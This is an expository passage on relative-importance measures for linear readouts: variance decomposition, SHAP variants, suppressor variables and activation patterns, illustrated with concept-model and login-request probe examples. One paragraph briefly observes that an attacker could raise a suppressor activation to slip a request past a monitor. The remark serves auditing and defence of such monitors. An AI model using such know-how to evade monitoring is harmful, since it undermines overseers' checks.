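The argument for standardising is mostly practical. People read tables of coefficients whether or not the scales make sense, so a sensible automatic scale is better than whichever one the data file happens to use. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, cites a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on height, where the coefficient is 0.024 with height in inches and 1,549 with height in miles.

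Gelman prefers to divide by two standard deviations so that other variables can be compared with yes-or-no variables. A yes-or-no variable that is true half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the full step from no to yes is two standard deviations. A change of one standard deviation would compare, say, 0.25 with 0.75, which are not possible values. The procedure leaves yes-or-no variables on their original scale and divides the others by two standard deviations. If "external recipient" is a yes-or-no concept that is true of one message in ten, the helpdesk coefficients become 0.40, −0.60 and 0.50, and "external recipient" moves from last place to second. Gelman points out that uneven variables like this one remain awkward. Two standard deviations are then only 0.6, so using the full step from 0 to 1 may overstate the importance of something rare.

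Gelman also lists objections that apply whatever scale is chosen. King noted in 1986 that a predictor's standardised coefficient changes with the predictor's range, even if the regression stays the same. If a second helpdesk installs the same classifier and password activations vary three times as much there, the concept's standardised coefficient rises from 0.20 to 0.60. This would be a defect in a measure of the classifier alone, but it is reasonable for an auditor of one helpdesk, since the concept does move the scores more there. A difference in standardised coefficients between sites therefore does not show that the models differ. Greenland and colleagues raised similar doubts in 1986 about reading the coefficients causally.

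In 1994, Bring objected to rescaling coefficients by the predictors' ordinary standard deviations when the predictors are correlated. A coefficient describes what happens when one predictor changes and the others stay fixed, but the standard deviation comes from data in which they all vary. If two predictors with unit variance have a correlation of 0.9, fixing one reduces the other's standard deviation from 1 to $\sqrt{1-0.81}$, or about 0.44. A change of one full original standard deviation is therefore quite unusual when the other predictor is fixed.

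One could instead rescale by the smaller standard deviation. The square of the result is the explained variance that the regression loses when the predictor is dropped and the rest are refitted, which Darlington called usefulness. This is easy to interpret when deciding whether to keep a predictor. But predictors that can substitute for each other all look dispensable, and when correlations are strong, the losses can add up to a small part of the total explained variance, with the rest not assigned to any predictor.

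### Declared weights in published rankings

In rankings of universities and countries, an indicator's weight can be far from its realised importance. The makers of these rankings choose and publish the weights, so the formula is known, as it is for the linear head of a concept model. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) measures an indicator's importance by the fraction of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that indicator were fixed. When the relation between indicator and index is linear, this fraction is their squared correlation.

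Suppose a dean scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If publications have a variance of 7, the others each have a variance of 1, and none are correlated, the squared correlation with the total is 0.778 for publications and 0.111 for each of the others. Now suppose the dean standardises all three, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, while publications remain uncorrelated with both. The squared correlation is then 0.227 for publications and 0.657 for each of the others, so staff could fairly complain that teaching counts for nearly three times as much as publications.

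Real rankings show similar gaps between declared weights and measured importance. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, the teacher-to-student ratio had a declared weight of 20%, but its measured effect was only 9% of the total after Paruolo and colleagues rescaled the effects to sum to one. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and life expectancy 33%, yet holding either one constant would have removed about 80% of the variance in the index. The developers often could not have corrected this by choosing other weights. Paruolo and colleagues derived the only set of weights that produces a given pattern of importance, and for most of the six indices they studied, matching the declared pattern required some negative weights.

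The measure itself accounts for some of the gap. The four indicators in the Human Development Index correlate with one another at 0.70 to 0.81, so each would predict the total well even if its weight were zero. Suppose an index has two indicators with equal variance, a correlation of 0.9, and weights of 1 and 0. Fixing the second indicator would remove 81% of the index's variance, even though the index doesn't use it.

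### The shared part of the variance

For a linear score with weights $w_k$, standard deviations $\sigma_k$ and correlations $\rho_{jk}$, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2 + 2\sum_{j<k} w_j w_k \sigma_j \sigma_k \rho_{jk}$$

Each term in the first sum belongs to a single predictor, while each term in the second belongs to a pair. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero and it is obvious how to divide the total among them. The helpdesk concepts would then contribute 0.04, 0.09 and 0.0225, or 26%, 59% and 15% of the total.

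Now suppose that messages about passwords tend to be routine, so that the activations of those two concepts have a correlation of 0.8, while "external recipient" is uncorrelated with both. The cross term is 2 × 0.2 × (−0.3) × 0.8 = −0.096. It is larger in size than any concept's own term, and it reduces the variance of the score from 0.1525 to 0.0565, because a message that gains points for mentioning a password usually loses points for its routine wording. The algebra does not determine how to divide the −0.096 between the two concepts. More data would not help, since the weights and the correlation are already exact.

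Statisticians have proposed several rules for measuring the importance of correlated predictors. A clear test of these rules is a score with two predictors that have unit variance, a correlation of 0.9, and weights of 1 and 0, so the score equals the first predictor.

**Pratt's product** splits each cross term equally between the two predictors. For a linear readout, it equals the covariance between a concept's contribution and the score, divided by the variance of the score. In the test case, the second predictor's contribution is always zero, so the first predictor gets 100% and the second gets 0%. In the helpdesk example, "mentions a password" gets 0.04 − 0.048 = −0.008, which is −14% of the total.

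**LMG**, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in 1980, adds the predictors to a regression one at a time. Each predictor gets credit for the rise in $R^2$ when it enters, and LMG averages this credit over all $p!$ orders of the $p$ predictors:

$$\text{LMG}_k = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\pi}\left[R^2(S_k(\pi)\cup\{k\}) - R^2(S_k(\pi))\right]$$

Here $S_k(\pi)$ is the set of predictors that come before $k$ in the order $\pi$. In the test case, when the first predictor enters before the second, it explains all the variance and the second adds nothing. In the reverse order, the second explains 81% and the first adds the remaining 19%. Averaging over the two orders gives the first predictor 59.5% and the second 40.5%. These shares are Shapley values, which SHAP also computes by averaging over orders, but here they divide explained variance.

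**PMVD**, or proportional marginal variance decomposition, which Feldman designed, also averages over orders but gives them unequal weights. An order's weight is proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{p-1}\frac{1}{R^2 - R^2(\text{first } i \text{ predictors})}$$

so orders that leave little unexplained early on count for most. In the test case, nothing remains unexplained once the first predictor has entered. The denominator is then zero, and in the limit that order takes all the weight, so the split is 100% and 0%. With two predictors PMVD has a simple form, which Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, derives: it divides the cross term in proportion to the predictors' own terms.

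**Relative weights**, as Johnson published them in 2000, avoid the long list of orders. (Hoffman used the same name for his own shares.) *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (Chang and Chen, 2025) describes the calculation in two stages. The first replaces the predictors with uncorrelated stand-ins that are as close to them as possible, and credits each stand-in with its squared correlation with the output. The second divides each stand-in's credit among the original predictors, in proportion to their squared correlations with it. In the test case, each stand-in has a correlation of 0.847 with its own predictor and 0.531 with the other one. Because the output is the first predictor, the stand-ins' credits are the squares of these correlations, 0.718 and 0.282. The first predictor receives 0.718 of the first credit and 0.282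 of the second, which gives 0.718 × 0.718 + 0.282 × 0.282 = 0.595.

| Measure | Weight 1 | Weight 0 | Mentions a password | Routine wording | External recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt | 100% | 0% | −14.2% | 74.3% | 39.8% |
| LMG | 59.5% | 40.5% | 14.2% | 46.0% | 39.8% |
| PMVD | 100% | 0% | 18.5% | 41.7% | 39.8% |
| Relative weights | 59.5% | 40.5% | 14.2% | 46.0% | 39.8% |

Relative weights always match LMG when there are two predictors. They also match in the helpdesk example, because the third concept is uncorrelated with the others. With three or more correlated predictors, the two methods usually differ a little.

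### Disputed axioms

Nearly everyone wants the shares to add up to the explained variance. The serious disputes are over two other requirements. Non-negativity means that no share is below zero, and Pratt's product fails this requirement. Exclusion means that a predictor with a weight of zero gets a share of zero, but LMG and relative weights both violate this. According to Grömping, PMVD is the only known method that satisfies both requirements.

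Negative shares are less of a problem in an audit than in a pie chart. The −14% for "mentions a password" means that this concept's contributions tend to be above average on messages whose scores are below average. This pattern in the traffic is useful to know about, because an overseer who knew only the weight of +2.0 would expect the opposite. LMG and PMVD give positive shares, so an overseer who relied on them would not see it. But a negative share is easy to misread as a negative weight, and Grömping notes that even today's advocates of Pratt's method want analysts to find the cause of a negative share before drawing conclusions about importance.

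Someone looking for causes should not insist on exclusion, the rule that a predictor with a zero coefficient gets no credit. This rule looks harder to oppose, because it seems wrong to give a predictor 40% of the credit for a score that doesn't use it. But Grömping describes two causal diagrams that lead to the same regression. In the first, predictor A influences B and C, which both influence the outcome. A's coefficient is zero once the regression includes B and C, although changing A would change the outcome. In the second, B influences A and C, while A influences nothing. A's coefficient is zero here too, and now A deserves no credit. The regression can't distinguish these cases. As a hedge, LMG moves some credit from the stronger of two correlated predictors to the weaker one, and their shares become equal as the correlation approaches 1.

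This argument works well for regressions on the world, but it only partly applies to a model's own score. In a typical concept model, the network computes all the concept activations from the input, and none of them influences another. Changing an activation with zero weight therefore cannot change the score, so its importance should be zero when the question is what the head uses. The argument applies again when the question is about the messages. A sender's hurry may lead them to write about passwords and skip the pleasantries, and hurry then raises the score through both effects, even if the head gives a concept called "hurried" zero weight.

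In *The Importance of Variable Importance*, Coleman (2022) recommends LMG for explanation and PMVD for prediction. In simulations with four predictors, Grömping found that PMVD's shares varied distinctly more from sample to sample than LMG's when the predictors were positively correlated. An auditor who has the model's exact weights should see less of this variation than a researcher who must estimate them, because the auditor only has to estimate the variances and correlations.

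Another of Pratt's axioms that matters for AI systems requires that recombining some of the predictors into new ones leave the group's total share unchanged. An auditor would want this where a lender can describe the same applicants either by income and spending or by the sum and difference of the two. Grömping says that only Pratt's product meets the requirement, and doubts that the requirement is reasonable, since the new predictors also have new correlations with everything outside the group. Coleman lists it as a property of LMG. Both can be right, depending on how the group enters the regression. Suppose the score equals $x_3$, which has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$ and none with $x_2$. LMG gives $x_3$ a share of 59.5%. If $x_1 + x_2$ replaces $x_2$, the predictors carry the same information, but the share of $x_3$ drops to about 53%. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always enter as a block, $x_3$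 gets 59.5% either way. So an auditor who uses LMG on features with arbitrary axes should first group them and enter each group as a unit.

### Fertility in nineteenth-century Switzerland

Grömping compared the measures on data from 182 Swiss provinces in 1888. The regression predicts a fertility index from five percentages: men in agricultural jobs, army draftees with the top mark in an examination, draftees educated beyond the minimum level, Catholics, and infants who died within a year. It explains 50.2% of the variance. The table gives each measure's shares as percentages, rescaled to sum to 100.

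| Measure | Agriculture | Examination | Education | Catholic | Infant mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 5.8 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 10.2 | 0.3 |
| Loss if dropped | 16.2 | 9.6 | 61.9 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| Squared standardised coefficient | 7.1 | 13.5 | 72.7 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Pratt | 6.9 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| LMG | 6.1 | 38.7 | 45.9 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| Relative weights | 6.5 | 36.1 | 47.7 | 9.0 | 0.8 |
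| PMVD | 4.8 | 23.5 | 64.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |

Education ranks first in every row, but the importance of the examination results depends on the measure. They are almost level with education by squared correlation but fourth by the loss from dropping them. LMG gives them 38.7% and PMVD gives them 23.5%. Pratt's product is close to PMVD here, and relative weights are close to LMG.

Adding the predictors in one fixed order, as some standard software does by default, is worse than any of these methods. When the examination is added before education, it gets 72.5% and education gets 12.4%. In the reverse order, they get 2.6% and 73.8%. Grömping calls this dependence on order "completely unreasonable" and drops the method from the comparison. LMG averages over such orders, so its 38.7% looks moderate partly because it averages extreme values.

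### The same choice for a single case

The exclusion question arises again when SHAP is used to explain individual decisions, because someone has to choose what to assume about the features not yet revealed. Conditional SHAP averages over cases that match the features revealed so far, while interventional SHAP averages over all cases, as though the hidden features were independent of the revealed ones.

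Suppose the predictors in the earlier test case are normally distributed with averages of zero, and the input has a first predictor of 2 and a second of 1. The score is 2. Interventional SHAP gives the centred contributions, 2 for the first predictor and 0 for the second. Conditional SHAP averages each predictor's contribution over the two orders in which they can be revealed. Starting with the second predictor raises the expected score from 0 to 0.9, because the predictors are positively correlated, and revealing the first then adds 1.1. In the other order, the first predictor adds 2 and the second adds nothing. The averages are 1.55 for the first predictor and 0.45 for the second.

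Interventional and conditional SHAP values are single-case versions of the variance shares. Across many inputs, the covariance between a predictor's interventional SHAP values and the score, divided by the variance of the score, is Pratt's product. The same calculation with conditional values gives LMG if the predictors are normally distributed. The second predictor's conditional value is always 0.45 times its activation, and the covariance between that activation and the score is 0.9, so its LMG share is 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405.

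People often describe conditional SHAP as "true to the data" and interventional SHAP as "true to the model". Supporters of the conditional version, including Aas, Jullum and Løland, object that the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of features that may never occur. This is a serious concern for a deep network but a much weaker one for a linear readout, where the same formula applies everywhere and unusual combinations do no harm. A letter explaining a loan refusal should use the interventional values, because it should not cite a factor to which the scorecard gives no points. An auditor looking for proxies might want the conditional values. If a protected characteristic has a weight of zero but receives a lot of conditional credit, the model's other inputs carry much of the same information.

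### Newer versions

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, extended PMVD to nonlinear models. They wanted to avoid "Shapley's joke", in which an input that is absent from a model's equations still gets a share of the variance because it correlates with one that is present. They showed that their measure, proportional marginal effects (PME), gives such inputs a share of zero.

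*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives an example of how large a Shapley share can be for an input the model barely uses. The output is $x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, where $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$ and none with $x_2$. The Shapley share of $x_3$ is 20.28%, while its PME share is 0.00005%. Deleting unused inputs before computing Shapley shares therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves in inputs with tiny weights, which can still get large shares.

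Cho and Joseph propose a version of PME for noisy data, called PRIME. It first selects the inputs that appear to help predict the output, then computes PME on those and assigns zero importance to the rest. They tested it on a standard function with five active inputs and a correlated proxy for each. With 100 observations and a correlation parameter of 0.9, PRIME's average error was about a seventh that of a noise-adjusted PME. The average size of SHAP values, computed from boosted decision trees, gave the proxies nonzero importance. This may not be a fault in SHAP, because trees fitted to 100 noisy observations may well split on a proxy. If they do, the nonzero importance is accurate for the fitted model, even though the true function ignores the proxy.

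On 1,030 measurements of concrete strength, PRIME ranked the water-to-binder ratio and the age of the concrete highest, which agrees with engineering knowledge. Cement came next. SHAP had the same top three, so the two methods differ mainly in how much importance they assign to the other inputs.

PRIME's consistency results assume that there is a unique smallest set of inputs containing all the predictive information. Two identical inputs violate that assumption. PRIME gives all the credit to whichever one its selection stage keeps, whereas PME on the full set splits the credit evenly between them. For a linear head with known weights, the selection stage is unnecessary because an overseer can see which weights are zero.

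Computing time is a more pressing concern for AI systems. LMG and PMVD both need the explained variance of every subset of predictors, which means about a billion subsets for 30 concepts and makes exact calculation infeasible for several hundred. Relative weights are popular mainly because they need only one matrix decomposition. Thomas and colleagues argued in 2014 that the method's theory is flawed and that people should stop using it. Chang and Chen reply that it makes sense as one of many possible two-stage methods, in which the first stage replaces the predictors with uncorrelated stand-ins and the second assigns credit back to the original predictors. They also found that an influential earlier simulation had generated some impossible correlation matrices and covered only a narrow range of cases. In their own, broader simulations, Johnson's way of building the stand-ins consistently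 outperformed the common alternatives, while the best way of assigning credit back depended on how the predictors were correlated. They measured performance by closeness to LMG, so their results give no reason to use relative weights to someone who rejects LMG because it credits zero-weight predictors.

### Sceptics

Some statisticians think it is a mistake to measure relative importance at all. Ehrenberg's 1990 reply to this literature was titled "The unimportance of relative importance", and Grömping lists Stufken and Christensen among others with reservations. Their main complaint is that a ranking takes the place of understanding how the predictors affect one another and the outcome. Grömping largely agrees, and recommends these measures only for rough assessment when no good causal model is available. People often ask for a division of variance because they want to know where to intervene,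 but an intervention can change the correlations as well as the predictor, and then the old shares no longer apply. If the helpdesk gave its staff a template that made every message sound routine, the −0.096 would vanish along with the variation in wording, and "mentions a password" would go from the smallest share under all four measures to the largest.

Coleman defends the measures as a gauge of practical significance. A large study can make a trivial effect statistically significant, but a share of explained variance at least lets the reader judge whether the effect is large enough to matter. This is a fair criticism of p-values, but it doesn't help anyone choose between LMG and PMVD. Grömping considers it "safe to predict" that statisticians will never agree on a single way to divide explained variance among correlated predictors.

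With a linear readout, an overseer could avoid the choice by reporting the terms of the variance. For the helpdesk, these are 0.04, 0.09, 0.0225 and −0.096, and they show more clearly than any of the percentages that the first two concepts largely cancel each other out. This approach becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows, since 200 concepts have 200 individual terms and up to 19,900 cross terms. Sorting the concepts into a few groups with little correlation between them makes the list short enough to read. If the groups are completely uncorrelated, Pratt, LMG, PMVD and relative weights give the same total for each group.

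## Predictors with large weights and no relation to the target

In Hoffman's example, the father's IQ correlates with the clinician's estimates but has a coefficient of zero. Conversely, a feature can have a large weight in a perfect readout but no correlation with what the readout predicts. Psychologists call such a feature a suppressor because it improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. They have written about suppressors since at least 1941, though Martin and Haufe (2026) note in *cc-Shapley* that the definitions in this literature partly contradict one another.

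Suppose a probe has to detect requests for login details. One activation, $x_1$, rises with such requests but also with the length of the message. Another, $x_2$, rises with length alone. Let $s$ be the strength of the request and $d$ the length, both with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that they are independent:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad \text{target} = s$$

The probe can recover the target $s$ exactly as $x_1 - x_2$, so its weights are 1 and −1. But $x_2$, the length, is unrelated to $s$, so $x_2$ alone gives no better prediction of $s$ than the average does.

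On a long message with $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, the activations are 4 and 3, the contributions are 4 and −3, and the score is 1. An overseer would probably read the −3 as a strong reason against flagging, although long messages are no less likely to contain a request. If the same request came in a message with $d = 10$, the contributions would be 11 and −10 and the score would still be 1. Centring would not change the contributions, because both averages are already zero.

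The other measures disagree about how much importance to give the suppressor.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Contribution at $s=1$, $d=3$ | 4 | −3 |
| Conditional SHAP value at the same point | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Pratt | 100% | 0% |
| LMG | 75% | 25% |
| PMVD | 67% | 33% |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

(The conditional SHAP values assume that $s$ and $d$ are normally distributed.) Pratt's product gives the suppressor, $x_2$, nothing because its correlation with the score is zero. LMG gives it 0.25, the average of the 0 it explains on its own and the 0.5 it adds when it enters after $x_1$ and raises $R^2$ from 0.5 to 1. PMVD gives no credit to a feature with zero weight, but the suppressor's weight is not zero, and its PMVD share is even larger than its LMG share.

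### Activation patterns

The last row of the table comes from brain imaging. Researchers fit classifiers to signals from many sensors, and often took large weights to mark the places where the brain does the task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warned that a surgeon who relied on a map of these weights could cut the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. In the paper's version of the example above, the distractor is a heartbeat that both sensors pick up.

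Their remedy is to model the data in the opposite direction. A readout computes an output $\hat{s} = w^\top x$ from the features. A forward model instead writes each feature as a multiple of the output plus noise:

$$x = a\,\hat{s} + \varepsilon$$

The vector $a$ is the activation pattern. If the noise is uncorrelated with the output, taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat{s}$ gives $\operatorname{Cov}(x, \hat{s}) = a \operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})$. Because $\hat{s}$ is itself $w^\top x$, the left-hand side equals $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Therefore

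$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

For the probe, this works out as

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). Each entry is the number of units by which a feature rises, on average, when the output rises by one. The zero for $x_2$ means that the messages with high scores are no longer than the rest.

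Multiplying each pattern entry by the matching weight gives Pratt's product. In the helpdesk example with correlated concepts, "mentions a password" has a weight of +2.0 and a pattern entry of about −0.07, and their product is the −14% that Pratt's method assigned to it.

Pattern entries and raw weights both depend on units, but they change in opposite directions. Moving a concept from a 0-to-1 scale to a 0-to-100 scale multiplies its pattern entry by 100 and shrinks its weight. To rank the entries, an analyst should first divide each one by its feature's standard deviation. Whether an entry is zero doesn't depend on the units.

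The pattern describes the readout's output, which may differ from the target. Suppose a penalty during training shrinks the second weight, so that the weights are 1 and −0.5. The output is then $s + 0.5d$, and the pattern is (1.2, 0.4). The 0.4 reflects a real effect, because long messages now get higher scores. An auditor can therefore use the pattern to check whether a readout has removed all of a nuisance or only part of it.

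### Discriminant and difference-of-means probes

Two common methods for finding the direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept can give very different directions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) trains a linear classifier to separate examples of the concept from random examples, and defines the concept activation vector as the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. A simpler method, which *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes alongside it, subtracts the average activations of the random examples from those of the concept examples.

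The activation pattern explains why. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class averages and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance of the features within each class. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a classifier, uses the weights $w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$. Multiplying by $\Sigma_W$ gives back $\delta$. The covariance matrix over all examples also includes the spread between the classes, but this only adds a multiple of $\delta$:

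$$\Sigma w = \delta + p(1-p)\,(\delta^\top w)\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the fraction of examples that have the concept. The activation pattern of a discriminant probe is therefore proportional to the difference between the class means. The classifier's direction differs from the difference of means because it also steers away from directions in which the activations are noisy. If the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every feature, there is nothing to steer away from and the directions agree.

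In a numerical example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first feature differs between them. Within each class, the features have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives the second feature, which has no class information, twice the weight of the first. Its weight vector is about 63 degrees from the difference between the class averages, which points along (1, 0).

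The large weight makes the classifier more accurate. With normally distributed data and equally common classes, the discriminant classifier gets about 1.0% of cases wrong, compared with about 6.9% for a classifier that uses the difference of means. The discriminant is therefore the better choice for an alarm, but an operator who wants to know which features change when the concept is present should look at the means, because ranking features by the discriminant's weights would put the wrong one first.

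### Concept vectors in image networks

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters in deep networks in *Navigating Neural Space*. They planted concepts in images, for example by adding a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset. They had each picture with and without the timestamp, so they could measure how the concept changed the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern-based vector, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference of means, was closer to this change than the weights of a support vector machine (a common linear classifier). The classifier was better at identifying which images contained the concept.

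The alignment result is less surprising than it looks, because a difference of averages is a natural estimate of an average difference. The experiments on uses of the vectors are better evidence. One used ten generated classes of cartoon birds, each defined by a single body part while the other parts varied at random. A network that classifies these birds well must be sensitive to the defining part. A sensitivity test based on the pattern vector detected this perfectly in three kinds of network. Tests based on classifier weights did worse in two of them and equally well in the third, ResNet18.

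In another experiment, Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's vector. Before this correction, 62% of VGG16's attribution heatmap fell on the timestamp. The pattern vector reduced this to 26%, whereas none of the four vectors made from classifier weights got it below 54%. With the pattern vector, ResNet18's accuracy on images that all carried the timestamp rose from 54% to 73%, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%. They think classifier weights may suit post-hoc concept models better than patterns, because such a model first has to detect whether each concept is present.

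### Tests with known suppressors

Researchers can test attribution methods on artificial data in which they know which features are suppressors. For *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023), Wilming, Budding and colleagues generated 8 × 8 pixel images with a class signal in the upper and lower left corners and a distractor in the upper left and upper right. Pixels in the upper right carry no information about the class, but a classifier can use them to remove the distractor from the upper left. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regressions, which were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength.

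They then scored each method by how well its importance values separated the signal pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Activation patterns came close to 1 at the highest strength. LIME, which fits a small linear model around one input, levelled off at around 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle a feature's values and measure how much worse the predictions get. The shuffling methods gave less importance to the lower left corner, which contains only signal, than to the upper right, which contains only distractor. A version of SHAP meant to allow for correlated features scored between activation patterns and the other methods.

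*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for similar cases. In the probe for login requests, deleting $x_2$ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, and shuffling it raises the error to 2. Deleting $x_1$ raises the error to 2, and shuffling it raises the error to 4, so under either method the suppressor is half as important as the feature that contains the signal. Deletion is also a standard test of whether an explanation is faithful to a model, so an explanation that credits length would pass.

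These results show that the methods assign importance to suppressors, but the 8 × 8 benchmark doesn't show that this is a mistake. The benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class. The activation pattern was nearly certain to score best because it is a covariance, which measures that association almost directly. If the benchmark instead counted the pixels that the classifier's output depends on, the upper right corner would be correct.

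It is also uncertain how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) added artificial signals to real recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain, varying the strength of the signal and the number of electrodes that received it. The classifiers' weights pointed to electrodes without a signal only when the signal was weak relative to the noise, and such electrodes rarely ranked among the top ten. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives when the signal was strong. The evidence comes from a single patient and one kind of signal, and the researchers concede that someone with real data can't easily tell which situation applies. Wilming and colleagues likewise say the effect probably varies a lot between applications, and recommend simulations that resemble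 the data at hand.

Activation patterns as defined above apply only to linear readouts. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend them with a method called PatternLocal. It fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, as LIME does. It then regresses the features of real training examples on the linear model's output, giving more weight to examples near the input. The result is an activation pattern for that neighbourhood. The neighbourhood can't be too small, because smoothly distributed data look equally spread in every direction within a tiny round region. The covariances that expose a suppressor then disappear, and the pattern turns back into the weights.

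PatternLocal was tested on 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels with simple block shapes hidden in noise. In the nonlinear tasks, the class depended on a combination of two shapes or on a shape that could move and rotate. PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on these tasks. But with moving shapes and correlated noise, two simple edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better, even though edge detectors don't use the network.

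The results on brain scans with artificial lesions depend on which error measure is used. The table gives two, and lower is better for both. The distance column shows how far the importance would have to move to match the true lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. The other column shows the share of importance that falls outside the lesions.

| Method | Distance, all regions | Outside lesions, all regions | Distance, top regions only | Outside lesions, top regions only |
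|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

Over all regions, PatternLocal is barely better than LIME and clearly worse than integrated gradients. Among regions with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal has the smallest distance. Integrated gradients puts less importance outside the lesions on average, but with very large variation between scans. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods' settings on validation images by comparing the explanations with the true maps. An auditor of a real system has no such maps, so these figures are probably optimistic for every method with tuned settings.

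### Does the model use a suppressor?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. People use explanations to find faults in models, make scientific discoveries and decide what to change in the world, and the paper argues that each of these uses requires the features marked as important to have that association. Suppressors don't have it, but most popular methods mark them as important anyway, so those methods can't be relied on for these purposes.

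The formulas and experiments support the claim about popular methods, but the claim about purposes is easier to dispute. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature that the model depends on, and dropping $x_2$ from the probe would halve the variance it can explain. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers may want this information, and say that no single explanation can serve developers, regulators and physicians alike. Their requirement is therefore best read as applying to questions about the target.

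The argument for crediting suppressors is that the model plainly uses them. If we edit the activation $x_2$ directly, raising it from 3 to 4 while holding $x_1$ at 4, the probe's score falls from 1 to 0. Wilming and colleagues reply that correlated features can't be manipulated independently. If we change the message instead by making it longer, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together and the score stays the same. Both calculations are right because they describe different interventions.

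Which calculation matters depends on whether anything can change $x_2$ alone. Ordinary variation in length can't, but an attacker might find odd text that raises $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ unchanged, and could then get a request past the monitor. The monitor's operator should therefore care about the weight on a suppressor, even if a scientist studying what such requests look like should ignore it.

Martin and Haufe give an example of a suppressor that helps with diagnosis but could badly mislead someone deciding what to do. A doctor tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. In their formula, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. About 15% of patients have diabetes, and the average breakfast contains 60 units of carbohydrate. For a glucose reading of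 129, the probability of diabetes is 15% after an average breakfast. It is 99.8% after a breakfast of 10 units and below 0.01% after one of 110, because the large breakfast accounts for the reading by itself. The doctor should therefore take breakfast into account. But a patient who saw "large breakfast" listed as a reason against diabetes might conclude that eating more would help.

They propose a version of Shapley values that sets the other features by intervention instead of conditioning on their observed values. In this example, it gives breakfast an importance of zero. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what. A doctor can draw one for glucose, but nobody can currently draw one for several thousand activations in a language model.

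Requiring each feature to be associated with the target on its own can exclude features that are informative only in combination. If two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product, neither feature is associated with the target, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe use a product of two features to argue that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. A linear readout on those two features can't use the product, so this objection matters mainly for nonlinear models.

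Each measure lends itself to a different mistake about the login probe.

| Measure | Question it answers | Wrong conclusion about length |
|---|---|---|
| Weight or contribution | How does the score change if only this activation changes? | Long messages are less suspicious. |
| Activation pattern | How do high-scoring messages differ from low-scoring ones? | The probe would work as well without it. |
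| Pratt | How far do this feature's contributions rise and fall with the score? | It has no weight. |
| LMG | How much does this feature add, averaged over the orders of entry? | It predicts a quarter of the variation by itself. |

Activation patterns can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the network has a third activation, $x_3$, that equals $s$ plus some independent noise. The probe gives it a weight of zero because $x_1 - x_2$ is already perfect. But its pattern entry is 1, the same as for $x_1$, so an auditor who equated the pattern with use would wrongly expect deleting $x_3$ to change the scores. Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of map, for instance by keeping only features that appear in both. This removes $x_2$ and $x_3$, which is sensible for someone looking for signs of the target but would hide the suppressor, $x_2$, from the operator worried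 about attackers.

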